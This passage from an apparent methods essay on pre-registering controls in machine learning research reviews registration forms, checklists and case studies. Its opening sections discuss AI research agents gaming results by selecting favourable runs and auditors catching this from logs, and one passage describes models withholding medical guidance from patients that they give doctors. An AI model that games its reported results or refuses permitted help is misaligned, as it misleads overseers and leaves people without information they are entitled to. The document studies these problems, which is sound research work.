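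Agents that can easily rerun experiments do not always exploit this to game their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers read the raw model calls and all the code behind two agent-written papers and found no significant attempts at gaming. The agents had started with more marketable claims and gradually replaced them with negative results, which surprised the reviewers. Two case studies are too few to estimate how often agents game their results.

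### What full logs reveal

The reviewers could rule out hidden experiments in those two papers only because they had the logs. To measure how much logs help, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 machine-written projects, half of which involved selecting results after seeing test scores, and asked a language model to identify that half. Given only the paper, the model flagged 32% of the projects with selection and 25% of those without. Given the logs and code as well, it flagged 67% and 27%.

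A flag based on the paper alone is therefore very weak evidence of selection. It should raise a reader's confidence that selection occurred from 50% to only 56%, while a flag based on the full record should raise it to 71%. Access to the logs doubled the auditor's detection rate and added few false alarms, but the auditor still missed a third of the cases. Luo and colleagues used a model from 2025, and a newer one might find more.

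*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that records its work in a structured form at fixed checkpoints. Auditing agents checked claims more accurately from these records than from the output of other systems. The researchers had an interest in this result because they were testing their own system, but an auditor plausibly does better with an organised record than with thousands of loose files.

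Even with good records, checking that each number in a paper appears somewhere in the experiment files is not enough to verify it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numerical claims in machine-written papers and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A search for the number alone would accept 87% to 95% of these. They built a stricter program that also checks whether the surrounding text identifies the right source. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified, though it certified only about a quarter of all claims.

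Selection can also pass the stricter check. In the invented example, Paper B reported that its random network scored 68%, and one of its random networks did. A program that traces each number to its source would confirm the 68% but would not reveal that the first seed scored 79%. To detect the selection, an auditor has to start from the runs in the log and ask why some are missing from the paper.

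Automated reviewers may also discourage full reporting. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites audits in which automated reviewers overrated papers written by language models and marked down critical statements or warnings about risk. If developers use such reviews to train or select research systems, a system could score better by leaving out a control that casts doubt on its main result.

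A log omits any control that nobody ran, so if an agent never tries the closest existing method, an auditor can notice the gap only from the plan, the related work or their own knowledge of the field. Runs outside the log are even harder to detect. A researcher could run a system ten times for about $90, choose the paper with the best result, and submit it with a complete and accurate log of that run, which would contain no trace of the other nine.

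## Ways of recording the choice, and a trial with researchers

Even a complete log of a study's runs does not show which controls the researchers meant to run. A plan can show this if it is specific enough to check and readers have reason to believe its date. Most registration forms come from fields that study people. The form on AsPredicted, a public registry, includes a question about which conditions researchers will assign participants to. For natural language processing (NLP), *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) provides a separate list of questions. The short list covers the hypotheses, the model architecture, its settings and the data, but not the baselines.

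### A form in two phases

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a form that covers baselines. Researchers complete phase A before they train any model, and phase B after they settle on a final model but before they score it on the test data. Researchers usually find a good model by training several, so requiring them to name one at the start would get in their way. The test can still be fair if nobody has used the test data to choose the model.

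Phase A has nine fields and phase B has five. The ones that matter most for controls are below, with Hofman and colleagues' sample answers for a model that predicts who survived the *Titanic*.

| Field | What researchers record | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| A.8 | Which baselines, if any, they will compare with their method | Logistic regression with the same features |
| B.2 | How they trained their model, including seeds, settings and computing budget | Seed 42, 100 trees, ten-fold cross-validation |
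| B.3 | Whether they have already accessed the test data | No |
| B.5 | Any changes since phase A | Two more features dropped (sex and age) |

Phase A comes before training because researchers can pick a favourable version of a problem without using the test data. Hofman and colleagues cite an earlier study of social media posts in which a model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts could be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. When the task was to predict the number of re-posts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both versions during training could publish the first as a success and leave out the second.

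Field A.8 would not have stopped paper B from weakening its text classifier. The sample answer names a baseline but not its settings or tuning budget, and researchers fill in B.2 for their own method. They could name a strong baseline in phase A, tune it badly, and still complete both phases truthfully. By phase B, they also know how the baseline did on the validation data, so they could use B.5 to replace a baseline that did too well. Readers would see that it had been replaced, which is a gain, but B.5 does not require researchers to give a reason or the old baseline's score.

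### Six students and a survey on depression

Hofman and colleagues tried out the form with six doctoral students in machine learning. Each student had a 90-minute video session with two of the researchers and used the form while building a model to predict depression in teenagers. The data came from a 2016 survey of 12th graders, with 12 questions that could serve as the outcome and 24 as predictors. Before the session, the doctoral students received a copy of the data with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could study each variable but not how the predictors related to the outcomes.

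Several students listed options where the form called for a decision, and the researchers had to remind them to commit to one. One student wanted to register both a classification and a regression. Another considered registering two ways to fill in missing answers. Registering two options lets researchers choose between them later, unless they also state which result they will report. At least one student kept to the registered plan of filling in missing answers with the mean, even after deciding that the most common answer would be better.

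Afterwards, the researchers asked the students what they would do if their model scored lower on the test data than they had expected. Three said they would look for the cause but would not report a new score from the same test data. The other three said they would use the test data again, although they had just used the form and heard the researchers explain its purpose. One would try a smaller model, one would retune the settings and then try different combinations of features, and one would use the test accuracy to check whether changes had helped. If a paper left out these steps, its final score would be too optimistic.

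Three out of six is weak evidence about researchers in general, since it is compatible with a true share anywhere from 12% to 88%. The students were also answering a hypothetical question, and they might do better or worse with a real paper at stake. Hofman and colleagues think that, without the form, several students would have tried both classification and regression and chosen between them based on the training results. That is plausible, but no group did the task without the form, so the trial cannot show how much difference the form made.

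The trial provides no direct evidence about registering controls, because Hofman and colleagues left out field A.8. They did not expect the students to know the literature on predicting depression well enough to tell which baselines were strong. In the blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, lists straw-man baselines, picked after comparing the test accuracy of several, among the problems that registration might reduce. The students' vague answers in other fields suggest that many researchers would name a baseline without its settings. Whatever form is used, researchers also cannot register a strong baseline that they have never heard of.

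### What different records prove

Few records establish all three things a reader needs to know before relying on a plan: that it existed by the stated date, that nobody has changed it since, and that the researchers had not already seen the results.

Public registries such as AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework set the date on each plan, so researchers cannot backdate it. Researchers can keep a plan private until they publish, which protects them from competitors. Even with a correct date, however, van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest researcher could register several plans and cite only one, or register a study after running it.

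Hofman and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers could commit the completed forms to their code repository. This takes almost no extra work, but it is weaker evidence. In Git, a commit's date normally comes from the researcher's computer, and the repository's owner can move a tag or rewrite the history. A tag is more convincing if the researchers published the repository at the time, because other people may have copies of the original.

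Some researchers also print a hash of the plan, as in *What Does a Harness Repair?*. Anyone with a copy of the plan can recompute the hash to check that the file has not changed since the hash was made. If the hash first appears in the finished paper, though, the researchers could have written the plan the day before. They could avoid this by publicly posting the hash on the day they write the plan, which would not reveal the plan's contents. Alternatively, they can deposit the plan itself in an outside archive, as in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), whose protocol is in dated snapshots at Software Heritage, an archive of source code.

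An outside date still does not show what the researchers had seen. In that same study, the researchers saw some outcomes earlier than planned because their software scored each model as soon as it finished training. Readers know this only because the paper discloses it. Modgil guarded against such accidents with code that would not open a sealed test set unless the registration was committed and unmodified. This prevents mistakes, but someone who controls both the code and the data can get around it. Thomas and colleagues have the strongest evidence that they had not seen results beforehand, because the models they registered for did not yet exist.

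When plans change, researchers can record the changes in an append-only log, where they add dated entries and never edit old ones. *Gubernaut* (2026) followed this rule when it added a fourth model family to a frozen table of results. The extension could add rows and columns but not change existing cells. The most useful entries also state what the researchers knew at the time. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) separates three training runs made before its freeze from ten added afterwards, and an amendment in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) states that the researchers had read no answers or scores from the test it covers. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous one, which makes tampering visible because editing an old entry changes every later hash. The log's owner could still rebuild the whole chain undetected unless someone outside the project holds a recent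 hash.

Researchers can deposit the trained baseline model as well as the plan. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) cites a proposal by Gallitto and colleagues to publish a model's weights before testing it on outside data. If researchers did this for the baseline too, readers could check that nobody had swapped it for a weaker version.

Peer review of the plan doesn't rule out that the authors had already run the study. But if reviewers change the design, any existing results are for the old design.

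### What reporting checklists cover

Most machine learning researchers do not register plans, but many have to complete a checklist when they submit a paper. A checklist could include the date the authors chose each control, but two prominent checklists do not.

REFORMS is a checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning, and its 19 authors include Hofman, Hullman and Gundersen. One of the 32 items in Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues' *REFORMS checklist template* is a justification that the baselines are appropriate. Under the guidelines, authors should explain how they tuned the baselines and why the comparison is fair. Paper B could meet this requirement by defending its whole-word classifier as a standard choice. Another guideline would be harder to meet because it covers every model trained during the study. Read literally, that includes the character-based classifier that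 scored 88%. The checklist doesn't cover when or why the authors replaced that classifier.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers without a completed checklist. The 2026 version has 16 questions, and none is about whether the baselines were a good choice. Baselines appear only in a guideline that authors should provide scripts to reproduce the results for the new method and the baselines, and state which experiments the scripts omit. Under a more relevant guideline, authors should disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on omitted experiments that failed. Paper B could truthfully say that it used more without mentioning the 88%.

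### A register for four controls

Researchers can record more about each control without writing a long plan. Suppose they want to claim that a large language model represents the harmfulness of requests, that it learned to do so in training, and that it represents harmfulness better than a smaller model does. They have 1,000 prompts and hold back 400 for the test. On 2 March, before training any probes, they register three controls. A reviewer later asks for a fourth. By the time the paper appears, the register looks like this:

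| | Shuffled labels | Random network | Smaller model | Word classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival explanation | The procedure gives high scores whatever the labels | Untrained layers preserve enough of the input | A smaller model represents harmfulness just as well | The words alone separate the prompts |
| Specification | Same probe; layer chosen again for each shuffle | Same architecture; random weights with the trained weights' variance; layer chosen again for each network | Same probe, on one named model | Logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs; penalty chosen from 20 values on the training prompts |
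| Seeds and draws | 99 shuffles, seeds 1–99 | 39 networks, seeds 1–39 | One model | One fit, with no random step |
| Pass rule | Probe beats all 99 (p = 0.01) | Probe beats all 39 (p = 0.025) | Probe on the large model wins a paired test on the 400 prompts (p < 0.05) | Probe wins a paired test on the 400 prompts (p < 0.05) |
| Date chosen | 2 March | 2 March | 2 March | 14 May |
| Known at the time | No scores | No scores | No scores | The probe's 90%; both completed controls |
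| Run? | Yes, 9 March | Yes, 10 March | No | Yes, once, 20 May |
| Result | Highest score 57%; passed | Highest score 72%; passed | None | 81%; passed |
| Change and reason | None | None | Dropped on 12 March, after the 90%; the model cannot read 130 prompts in full | Added; a reviewer requested it |

Each of these entries removes a choice that could change the result. In the retests of sparse autoencoders, for example, the random networks' behavior depended on the variance of their weights. Choosing the layer again for every shuffle and random network puts them through the same selection as the real probe.

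The paired test compares the probe and the word classifier on the same prompts. Suppose the probe is right on 58 prompts that the classifier gets wrong, and the classifier is right on 22 that the probe gets wrong. The difference is 36 prompts, or nine percentage points. If the two were equally good, each of the 80 prompts on which they differ would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split this uneven in the probe's favour would occur by chance less than one time in 1,000.

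The two controls that went to plan need only a pointer to the register. For the smaller model, the paper should print a sentence such as:

> We planned to run the same probe on a smaller model as a control. We dropped this control on 12 March, after the main probe had scored 90%, because 130 of the 1,000 prompts are too long for the smaller model. We therefore make no claim about whether the larger model does better.

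This sentence gives up the third part of the claim, which was the part that the smaller model was supposed to test. It also lets readers question the decision. The researchers could have compared the two models on the other 870 prompts, and they knew the main result when they decided not to. For the added control, the paper should print:

> After seeing our main result, a reviewer asked for a classifier that uses only the words of each prompt. We ran it once, to the reviewer's specification, and it scored 81%, while the probe scored 90%.

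The pass rule for the word classifier should go into the register before 20 May, along with a commitment to withdraw the claim if the probe fails. With both recorded, adding the control cannot raise the false-positive rate. The register also needs a way to record controls that ran but produced no usable result. The ledger in *Natural Ungrokking* marks such a test as unscoreable and never counts it as a pass or a failure.

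### Objections from researchers

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, present the main objections as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One objection is that much good work is exploratory. Pires and colleagues, for example, found that a multilingual version of BERT transfers knowledge best between languages with similar structures, but they could hardly have listed in advance every language feature that might matter. The supporter of registration replies that exploratory work would not have to register. The critic answers that authors could still find a matching hypothesis in an old paper afterwards and present their exploration as a test of it. If registered papers gain prestige, supervisors may also steer students away from exploration.

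This objection is weaker for controls than for hypotheses, because the rival explanations for a probe's score are much the same whatever the probe finds. A researcher who wants to explore forty concepts can commit to shuffled labels, random networks and a word classifier for all forty before looking at any of them.

Deciding when to register is harder. In a drug trial, researchers can register before they treat the first patient, but most NLP papers reuse well-studied datasets. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates examining ten wounded soldiers to test one theory about the heart and another about the brain, then registering only the theory that fits. Requiring registration before data collection would prevent this, but would allow only one registered study per dataset. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest collecting a new test set, or registering only the part of the study that is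 still to come, such as a human evaluation of the model's output. Researchers can also register a control that nobody has run, even on an old dataset, as long as they disclose what they already know.

How much work pre-registration adds depends on who has to read the plan. Van Miltenburg and colleagues say that registration has added little work to their own projects, though two of the six students in the trial expected it to be a burden. Peer review of plans takes more time. The critic in the dialogue says that NLP experiments are quick and that the reviewers are researchers themselves, so reviewing plans would save computing but not working hours. The supporter replies that commenting on an early draft takes far less time than writing a paper, and that experiments are becoming more expensive. Bell and Kampman also argue that early feedback matters more as computing costs rise. For controls,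 this suggests reviewing plans when a baseline takes weeks to train, and using a simple register when a control runs in minutes.

Søgaard and colleagues also warn that registration could increase publication bias if journals still prefer positive results and researchers therefore register only studies that seem sure to succeed. Similarly, researchers who have to commit to a list of controls may choose ones they expect to beat, and registering the list early would make these weak controls look more respectable.

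Several students in the trial noticed that researchers could register a plan and then depart from it without saying so. One suggested automatically logging and time-stamping each step of data preparation and training. Hullman agrees that registration is still an honour system, and warns against treating it as proof of good science. She values it more as a way for researchers to avoid fooling themselves, a benefit that does not depend on outsiders being able to verify the date.

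### Registered reports and the workshops

In a column for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Gundersen looked for a case against registered reports in AI. He checked the websites of the 20 top-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports. He then considered six possible excuses, including that AI research is mostly theoretical and that it is already rigorous, and rejected them all. For example, he cites a survey which found that 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental. He concluded that he could not build a case against the format. (The first AI journal to introduce it, as Gundersen and colleagues noted in 2023, was one on recommender systems.)

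Gundersen accepts that registered reports do not suit every study. They are useful only for testing hypotheses, and the extra round of review slows down researchers racing to publish a new idea. They also fit poorly with conferences, where most AI researchers publish. A conference usually has one deadline and one round of reviews, while a registered report needs one review before the experiments and another after them. If a conference accepted a plan and the researchers did not finish in time, it would have to publish a paper without results or withdraw its acceptance.

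Organisers of a series of workshops tried to solve this by separating the two stages. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, they ran a pilot at NeurIPS in 2020 and a full review cycle in 2021. Authors submitted a paper with an experimental protocol but no results, and reviewers judged the arguments and the design, according to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*. The organisers' guide, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, says that the workshop did not formally publish the proposals. Authors could then run their experiments and submit the results to a separately reviewed proceedings series. The organisers welcomed negative results.

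Two volumes of workshop proceedings had appeared by 2023, although Søgaard and colleagues wrote that year that the workshops had apparently not yet led to publications. The first was Proceedings of Machine Learning Research's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2021), and Albanie, Henriques and colleagues (2022) edited the second. The volumes show that some machine learning researchers will submit a plan for review, carry it out and publish what they find. Readers cannot tell from them how many accepted plans never led to a results paper, and so cannot judge whether the format reduced publication bias. The series seems to have stopped there, since the computer science bibliography dblp lists no later proceedings in its entry *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*.

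Hofman and colleagues point out that these workshops tested registered reports, which depend on finding qualified reviewers for every plan. Ordinary pre-registration needs only a third party to date a document, so the end of the workshops is little evidence against it.

In 2026, NeurIPS accepts papers whose main contribution is a negative result, but reviewers judge them after the experiments are done. The NeurIPS guidelines also require the result to be surprising and to change how researchers approach an important question. A random network that unexpectedly matches a popular method might qualify, but a word classifier that does as well as yet another probe probably would not, so researchers who get the second result still have little reason to write it up.

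## Machine learning studies that fixed their controls in advance

Some machine learning researchers now fix their controls in advance without a workshop or journal asking them to. The three plans below come from studies of a cell biology model, the memories of AI agents, and the medical advice that language models give. A fourth study, of brain recordings, used a rule that makes later controls depend on earlier results.

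These case reports cannot show that planning improved the research, because the authors chose to write a plan and were not randomly assigned to do so. Several of the papers are unreviewed preprints, and two of the three plans were locked only in the authors' own files. The cases are still useful for seeing where a plan constrained its authors and where it left the important choice open.

### Five locked controls for a cell model

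Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026), in *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?*, tested Geneformer, a network pretrained on gene activity in single cells. Their data came from experiments that silence one gene at a time and then measure the activity of thousands of genes. The task was to predict from these measurements how strongly the silencing had changed the silenced gene's own activity. They kept Geneformer's weights fixed, trained small models on its output using stem cell experiments, and applied those models unchanged to experiments in two other cell types, RPE1 and K562.

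They specified five controls before they had any results. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects in the new cell types. A correlation of 1 means the predictions put the effects in exactly the right order, and −1 means they reverse it. The first and fifth rows show the models under test, and the other five show the controls.

| What the small model reads | RPE1 | K562 |
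|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's output | −0.139 | −0.267 |
| Random numbers | −0.034 | +0.032 |
| Gene activity, compressed at random | −0.156 | −0.264 |
| Geneformer's output, shuffled between rows | +0.044 | −0.004 |
| Geneformer's output plus four measures of overall response | −0.107 | −0.124 |
| The same, with the four measures shuffled | −0.138 | −0.266 |
| Geneformer's output plus four random numbers | −0.139 | −0.269 |

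The plan also prohibited adding a control after the primary results or changing a control's seed because its result looked unusual. The second rule would have stopped paper B from replacing the first seed of its random network with the fourth.

The random numbers served as a gate, a control that Geneformer's output had to beat in stem cells before the researchers could interpret its results elsewhere. If the output had been uninformative in stem cells, its failure elsewhere would have told the researchers little. The gate used R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions explain. Predicting the average every time scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. On 93 genes held back from training, Geneformer's output scored 0.1496 and the random numbers scored −0.0150. The difference was 0.1645, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1375 to 0.1920, so Geneformer passed.

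It then failed in both new cell types. The correlations were clearly negative and clearly below those of the random numbers. Shoeibi and Yousefi had written in the plan that they expected a negative or inconclusive result, so if the plan's date is right, they cannot have invented that expectation to fit the data. The compressed gene activity, which does not use Geneformer, did just as badly, so the failure does not seem to be peculiar to Geneformer. Readers would not have known this if the random numbers had been the only control.

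#### How hard the gate was to pass

A model trained on random numbers cannot be expected to do better on new genes than predicting the average. The gate therefore tested little more than whether Geneformer's R² was above zero. Of the 0.1645 gain, 0.0150 came from the random-number model doing worse than predicting the average. Compressed gene activity was a harder control, with an R² of 0.0387. Geneformer's R² was 0.1107 higher, but under the plan, losing to this control would not have closed the gate.

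The five controls did not include a much stronger predictor, the number of cells measured for each silenced gene. In the validation data, a linear model given only this number had an R² of 0.4325. That is nearly three times Geneformer's 0.1496, although the two scores come from different genes and are not strictly comparable. The cell count probably predicts the outcome so well because the outcome is based on a test statistic that compares treated cells with untreated ones, and such a statistic grows with the number of cells whenever there is a real difference.

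This affects how to interpret the failed transfer. For the two new cell types, Shoeibi and Yousefi had rebuilt the outcome from a fixed number of cells, and the rebuilt outcome was almost unrelated to the cell count. If Geneformer's output contains traces of the cell count, a model could use them to pass the gate in stem cells and then lose that advantage in the new ones, and neither result would be much evidence about biology. Comparing against random numbers cannot rule this out, because they contain no trace of the cell count. A baseline that used only the cell count would have been a better gate.

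This explanation is incomplete because it predicts correlations near zero in the new cell types, rather than the clearly negative ones observed. Shoeibi and Yousefi later tried to predict the logarithm of the cell count from Geneformer's output with a linear model, which never did better than predicting the average. They recorded this check as exploratory because they designed it after seeing the main results, and they do not treat it as ruling the explanation out. A linear model could easily miss the signal, because averaging over fewer cells leaves more noise in Geneformer's output but the noise has no consistent direction. The model that passed the gate was a random forest, which can respond to the size of the noise.

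#### What the lock prevented and what it cost

Shoeibi and Yousefi's plan named one procedure for choosing each small model and required a simple linear model as a secondary analysis. With Geneformer's output and the four measures of overall response, the primary model had correlations of −0.107 and −0.124. The linear model had correlations of +0.097, which was clearly above zero, and +0.020. Researchers free to choose between the models afterwards could have reported that transfer worked in one cell type, but the plan kept the negative result as the primary one.

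An earlier version of the manuscript left out the linear model that the plan required, and the authors restored it in a later amendment. The omission had made their negative finding look more clear-cut, so selective reporting can also favour a negative result.

Other parts of the plan weakened the evidence. It allowed only one draw of the random numbers, and Shoeibi and Yousefi declined to take more because they would have had to decide afterwards how many to use and how to combine them. They could have avoided this by registering 20 draws at the start. The plan also treated all 3,972 test rows as independent when calculating the interval for the gate, although the rows came from only 93 genes, so the interval may be too narrow. Shoeibi and Yousefi acknowledge this but kept the planned method. They could have added a second interval that allowed for the grouping and labelled it post hoc.

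The ban on late controls is stricter than necessary. Adding a control to a conjunction claim does no harm, and in Mahale's study of circuits, the later comparison showed that the registered one was misleading. A better rule would let researchers add controls if they record the date, and prohibit only replacing or dropping a control.

The evidence for the plan's dates is limited. Four amendments added secondary analyses before the first documented look at the outcomes in the new cell types, the last about 37 minutes before. The amendments entered version control 12 days later. The records that establish this order are all on the authors' machine and have a 28-hour gap, and Shoeibi and Yousefi state that the records cannot rule out an earlier, undocumented look. Readers therefore have to trust that the authors kept to the ban on changing the controls, though their detailed account of the gaps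 gives some reason to do so.

### A registered test that never ran

The same plan included a test of why transfer succeeded or failed. Shoeibi and Yousefi would check whether the four measures of overall response could be read from Geneformer's output. They had also written down how they would interpret each combination of results, in a table of whether transfer worked against whether the measures were readable.

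They never ran this test on the test genes because they had closed the test set after scoring it for the gate, before running the second analysis. They later ran it on the training and validation data only, and report the original question as unresolved. The study's result therefore falls in the "transfers poorly" row of their table, but its column is undetermined.

The authors ran another registered check late, after seeing the main results. Some of the silenced genes in the new cell types were also among the genes originally set aside for training (43 of 1,932 cases in RPE1 and 33 of 1,903 in K562), and the plan called for repeating the comparison without them. The plan did not specify how to calculate intervals, so the authors reused the method from the main analysis. No figure changed by more than 0.014. The delay gave the authors an opportunity to adjust the check, but they had little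 room to do so because the plan had already settled which cases to remove.

### Controls skipped by a stated rule

In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) examined five networks pretrained on EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. Their developers hope the networks' output will help with tasks such as detecting seizures or dementia. Zare tested whether it does on six tasks, using four kinds of control: stronger classifiers built on hand-designed features, copies of the network with random weights, shuffled labels, and networks further trained on scrambled labels.

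Running every control for every network and task would take up to 120 comparisons. Zare instead chose which controls to run based on which claims had survived, so a network that had already lost to the hand-designed features did not need the full set. This kind of shortcut is harmless for a conjunction claim, because losing to one control is enough for the network to fail.

The shortcut depends on what counts as surviving. Researchers who decide this case by case could stop testing a claim they like after its first success. A rule that keeps testing any claim with a positive lead, however uncertain, is safer because it errs towards more controls. The rule's wording matters more than the wording of a plan that runs every control, because the rule determines which results will exist.

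Skipping controls also loses information about how the networks behave. On a dementia task with 1,187 Korean recordings, simple features scored an AUC of 0.734, averaged over three diagnoses, and the five networks scored between 0.527 and 0.677. No network had a lead to explain, but Zare still compared the REVE network with a copy that had random weights. The random copy scored 0.667 and the pretrained network 0.570. Pretraining had apparently made the output less useful for this task, and Zare would not have found this by applying the rule strictly.

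REVE came closest to a defensible claim in detecting seizures, with data from 23 patients.

| Classifier input | AUC |
|---|---|
| REVE, pretrained | 0.793 |
| Hand-designed features, stronger classifier | 0.739 |
| REVE, random weights | 0.691 |
| Random features of the raw signal | 0.505 |

With only the last two rows as controls, REVE would have appeared to lead by at least ten points. Against the stronger classifier, its lead was 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 11.2. Because that interval includes zero, Zare did not accept the claim, as a conjunction rule requires. But the result is only weak evidence that REVE is no better than the stronger classifier. If REVE's true lead were 5.4 points, another study of the same size would have only about a 45% chance of a significant result. The chance of missing a real lead is the producer's risk described earlier, and including more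 patients would reduce it.

Even the stronger classifier lacked an obvious feature, signal amplitude. Seizures can produce unusually large signals, but the preprocessing rescaled each short stretch of the recording and so removed information about its amplitude. Zare points out that this ruled out a baseline that uses amplitude. The preprocessing was chosen before any control existed, and a plan that listed only the controls would not have revealed that it excluded one of the simplest baselines.

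Some comparisons are missing for reasons other than the rule. One network, BIOT, could not run on two tasks because their recordings lacked the channels or channel names it needs. On another task, REVE was scored on a different sample of recordings than the other networks, and Zare does not treat these scores as a matched comparison. Without these reasons, a reader could not tell whether an empty cell means that the rule made a control unnecessary or that the data made it impossible.

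### A comparison added later and labelled so

AI agents can store records of past work and reread them during later tasks. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much one such record helps in *What Is This Memory Useful For?* In their main experiment, a memory was the text of a web page that an agent had visited. A language model answered a question with and without the memory in its context, and the difference in its score was the memory's effect on that question.

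The plan's main measure was the reversal rate, the share of memories that help with one question and hurt with another. After registering the plan, Yang and colleagues added a comparison that undermined the idea that a high rate shows that the value of a memory depends on the question.

They considered a simple model in which the effect of memory m on task t is

effect = μ + a_m + b_t,

where μ is the average effect, a_m is how useful the memory is in general, and b_t is how much the task benefits from any memory. Suppose that a memory adds 1 point in general, that one task gains 2 points from any memory, and that another loses 2. The memory then helps by 3 points on the first task and hurts by 1 on the second. Its effect has reversed, although nothing about this memory suits the first task in particular. In simulations of this model, between 53.5% and 92.0% of memories reversed, depending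 on the settings. A high reversal rate is therefore what a researcher should expect even if each memory has a single fixed value. When Yang and colleagues fitted the model to their own data, the observed rates were lower than it predicted.

A second late analysis found that a seemingly strong result could be explained by unequal numbers of questions. None of 35 memories reversed on questions whose answers they contained, while 17 of 60 reversed on randomly chosen questions (p = 0.00015). But each memory was tested on an average of only 2.3 questions of the first kind, against 14.5 random ones, and more questions give a memory more chances to reverse. Yang and colleagues repeatedly drew random questions in the same numbers as the first kind. No memory reversed in 63% of these draws, so zero out of 35 was unremarkable.

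The paper's record of its plans labels the simple model as an unregistered diagnostic. Although the authors already knew their results when they added it, the late addition does little harm because they used the comparison to weaken their own planned headline claim, and anyone can check the algebra. If they had done only what they planned, the paper would have reported a measure that could not support its natural interpretation.

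The paper's change of emphasis is more awkward. Its main result is now a different registered comparison, in which memories raise the score by 0.33 more on questions whose answers they contain than on similar questions whose answers they lack (95% interval 0.21 to 0.46). The abstract leads with this result and does not mention reversals. A strict auditor could call that outcome switching, although the body of the paper says that Yang and colleagues designed the study to measure reversals, and the record names the original headline result. The new result is also less surprising, because a memory that contains the answer ought to help. The comparison is therefore partly a positive control, and Yang and colleagues say that it first of all validates their method.

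#### A failed screen and a missing placebo

The effect might have come from choosing memories because they contain the right answer. To check this, Yang and colleagues registered two other selection methods that did not use the answer. In the first, a language model judged whether the memory contained the information the question asked for. Accuracy on the pairs it chose rose from 15.6% without the memory to 50.0% with it, while accuracy on matched pairs fell slightly. The two changes differed by 37 percentage points, with an interval from 5 to 70. Using the second method, which relied on overlapping words, they found no effect.

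Yang and colleagues report both methods, and explain that reporting only the successful one would have meant choosing the method by its result. The second method, which chose pairs by word overlap, probably did not find useful memories, which would explain its failure. On 74% of its pairs, the model answered wrongly both with and without the memory, compared with 31% of the pairs chosen by the language model. Readers can judge this explanation only because the paper includes the failed method. The first method's interval comes close to zero, and readers should trust its result a little less knowing that it was one of two attempts.

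The original design also lacked a placebo, an irrelevant text of the same length as the memory. Adding any text can change a model's answer, so comparing answers with and without the memory cannot isolate the effect of its content. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate the effect of irrelevant text using memories paired with random questions. Adding those memories changed 11.8% of wrong answers to right and 14.5% of right answers to wrong.

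A later run comes close to supplying the placebo, and it addresses the objection about length better than anything in the plan. The authors padded the context without the memory with irrelevant pages until it was as long as the context with the full memory. On questions whose answers the memory contained, the full text still raised the score by 0.35, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.49. The authors label this run exploratory. A software fault also let some memories wrongly share a response, so the 0.35 figure excludes the affected pairs. Including them gives 0.37.

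The record lists nine registered analyses with every deviation the authors noted, including a sign error in the text of one plan. According to the record, a code repository held each plan before the relevant data existed. To preserve anonymity, the paper omits the identifiers needed to check those dates, so for now these registrations are also internal only.

### Pilot data and a failed prediction in IatroBench

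Gringras (2026) registered a plan for *IatroBench* with the Open Science Framework, an outside registry, before collecting the main data. The study tests whether language models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. In one case, a patient whose psychiatrist has retired has ten days of a sedative left and asks how to reduce the dose safely. The control is the same case presented by a psychiatrist. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the psychiatrist a schedule for reducing the dose in all five attempts but never gave one to the patient.

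Each answer received an omission score from 0 to 4, where 4 means the model did not engage with the problem at all. Across 22 pairs of cases and five models, answers to the patient's version scored 0.38 points higher on average than answers to the doctor's (p = 0.003), so the models left out more for patients.

#### Departures from the plan

The plan excluded pilot data from the main analyses, but 540 of the 785 scores behind the figure of 0.38 came from a pilot. This matters because the pilot may have suggested some of the hypotheses. Gringras discloses the change several times. A second scoring method, applied to different answers, also showed a gap, of 0.22 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.36), so the direction of the result does not depend on the pilot scores alone. Without the registration, readers could still have learned that most scores came from a pilot, but not that Gringras had promised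 to exclude them.

The paper also changes the analysis of its first hypothesis, that every model omits important information. In the published analysis, the result is significant for all six models (p < 0.0001 for each). The registered analysis, which averages the scores for each case and leaves out empty answers, gives a significant result for five models but not for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08). The summary table reports the unregistered result and puts the registered one in a footnote. Readers can tell from the registered plan which analysis was originally meant to be the main one.

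Empty answers matter even more for the comparison between patients and doctors. In the main run, GPT-5.2 returned no text for 73 of 220 doctors' questions and for none of the 220 patients' questions. The scoring rules give an empty answer the worst possible score. Counting empty answers makes GPT-5.2 look worse for doctors, with a gap of −0.52. Excluding them gives a gap of +0.41, in line with the other models. Someone choosing between these methods after seeing the scores could have picked the sign of the result. The plan already specified that empty answers would be excluded, and Gringras reports the gap both ways.

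Excluding empty answers is reasonable for studying what a model withholds, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model would want them counted, because a blank answer does not help a doctor. Nearly all of the empty answers had used up the maximum length, so the limit may have cut the model off before it wrote anything visible. Gringras did not record the information that could show whether the limit or a content filter was responsible.

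#### A registered failure left standing

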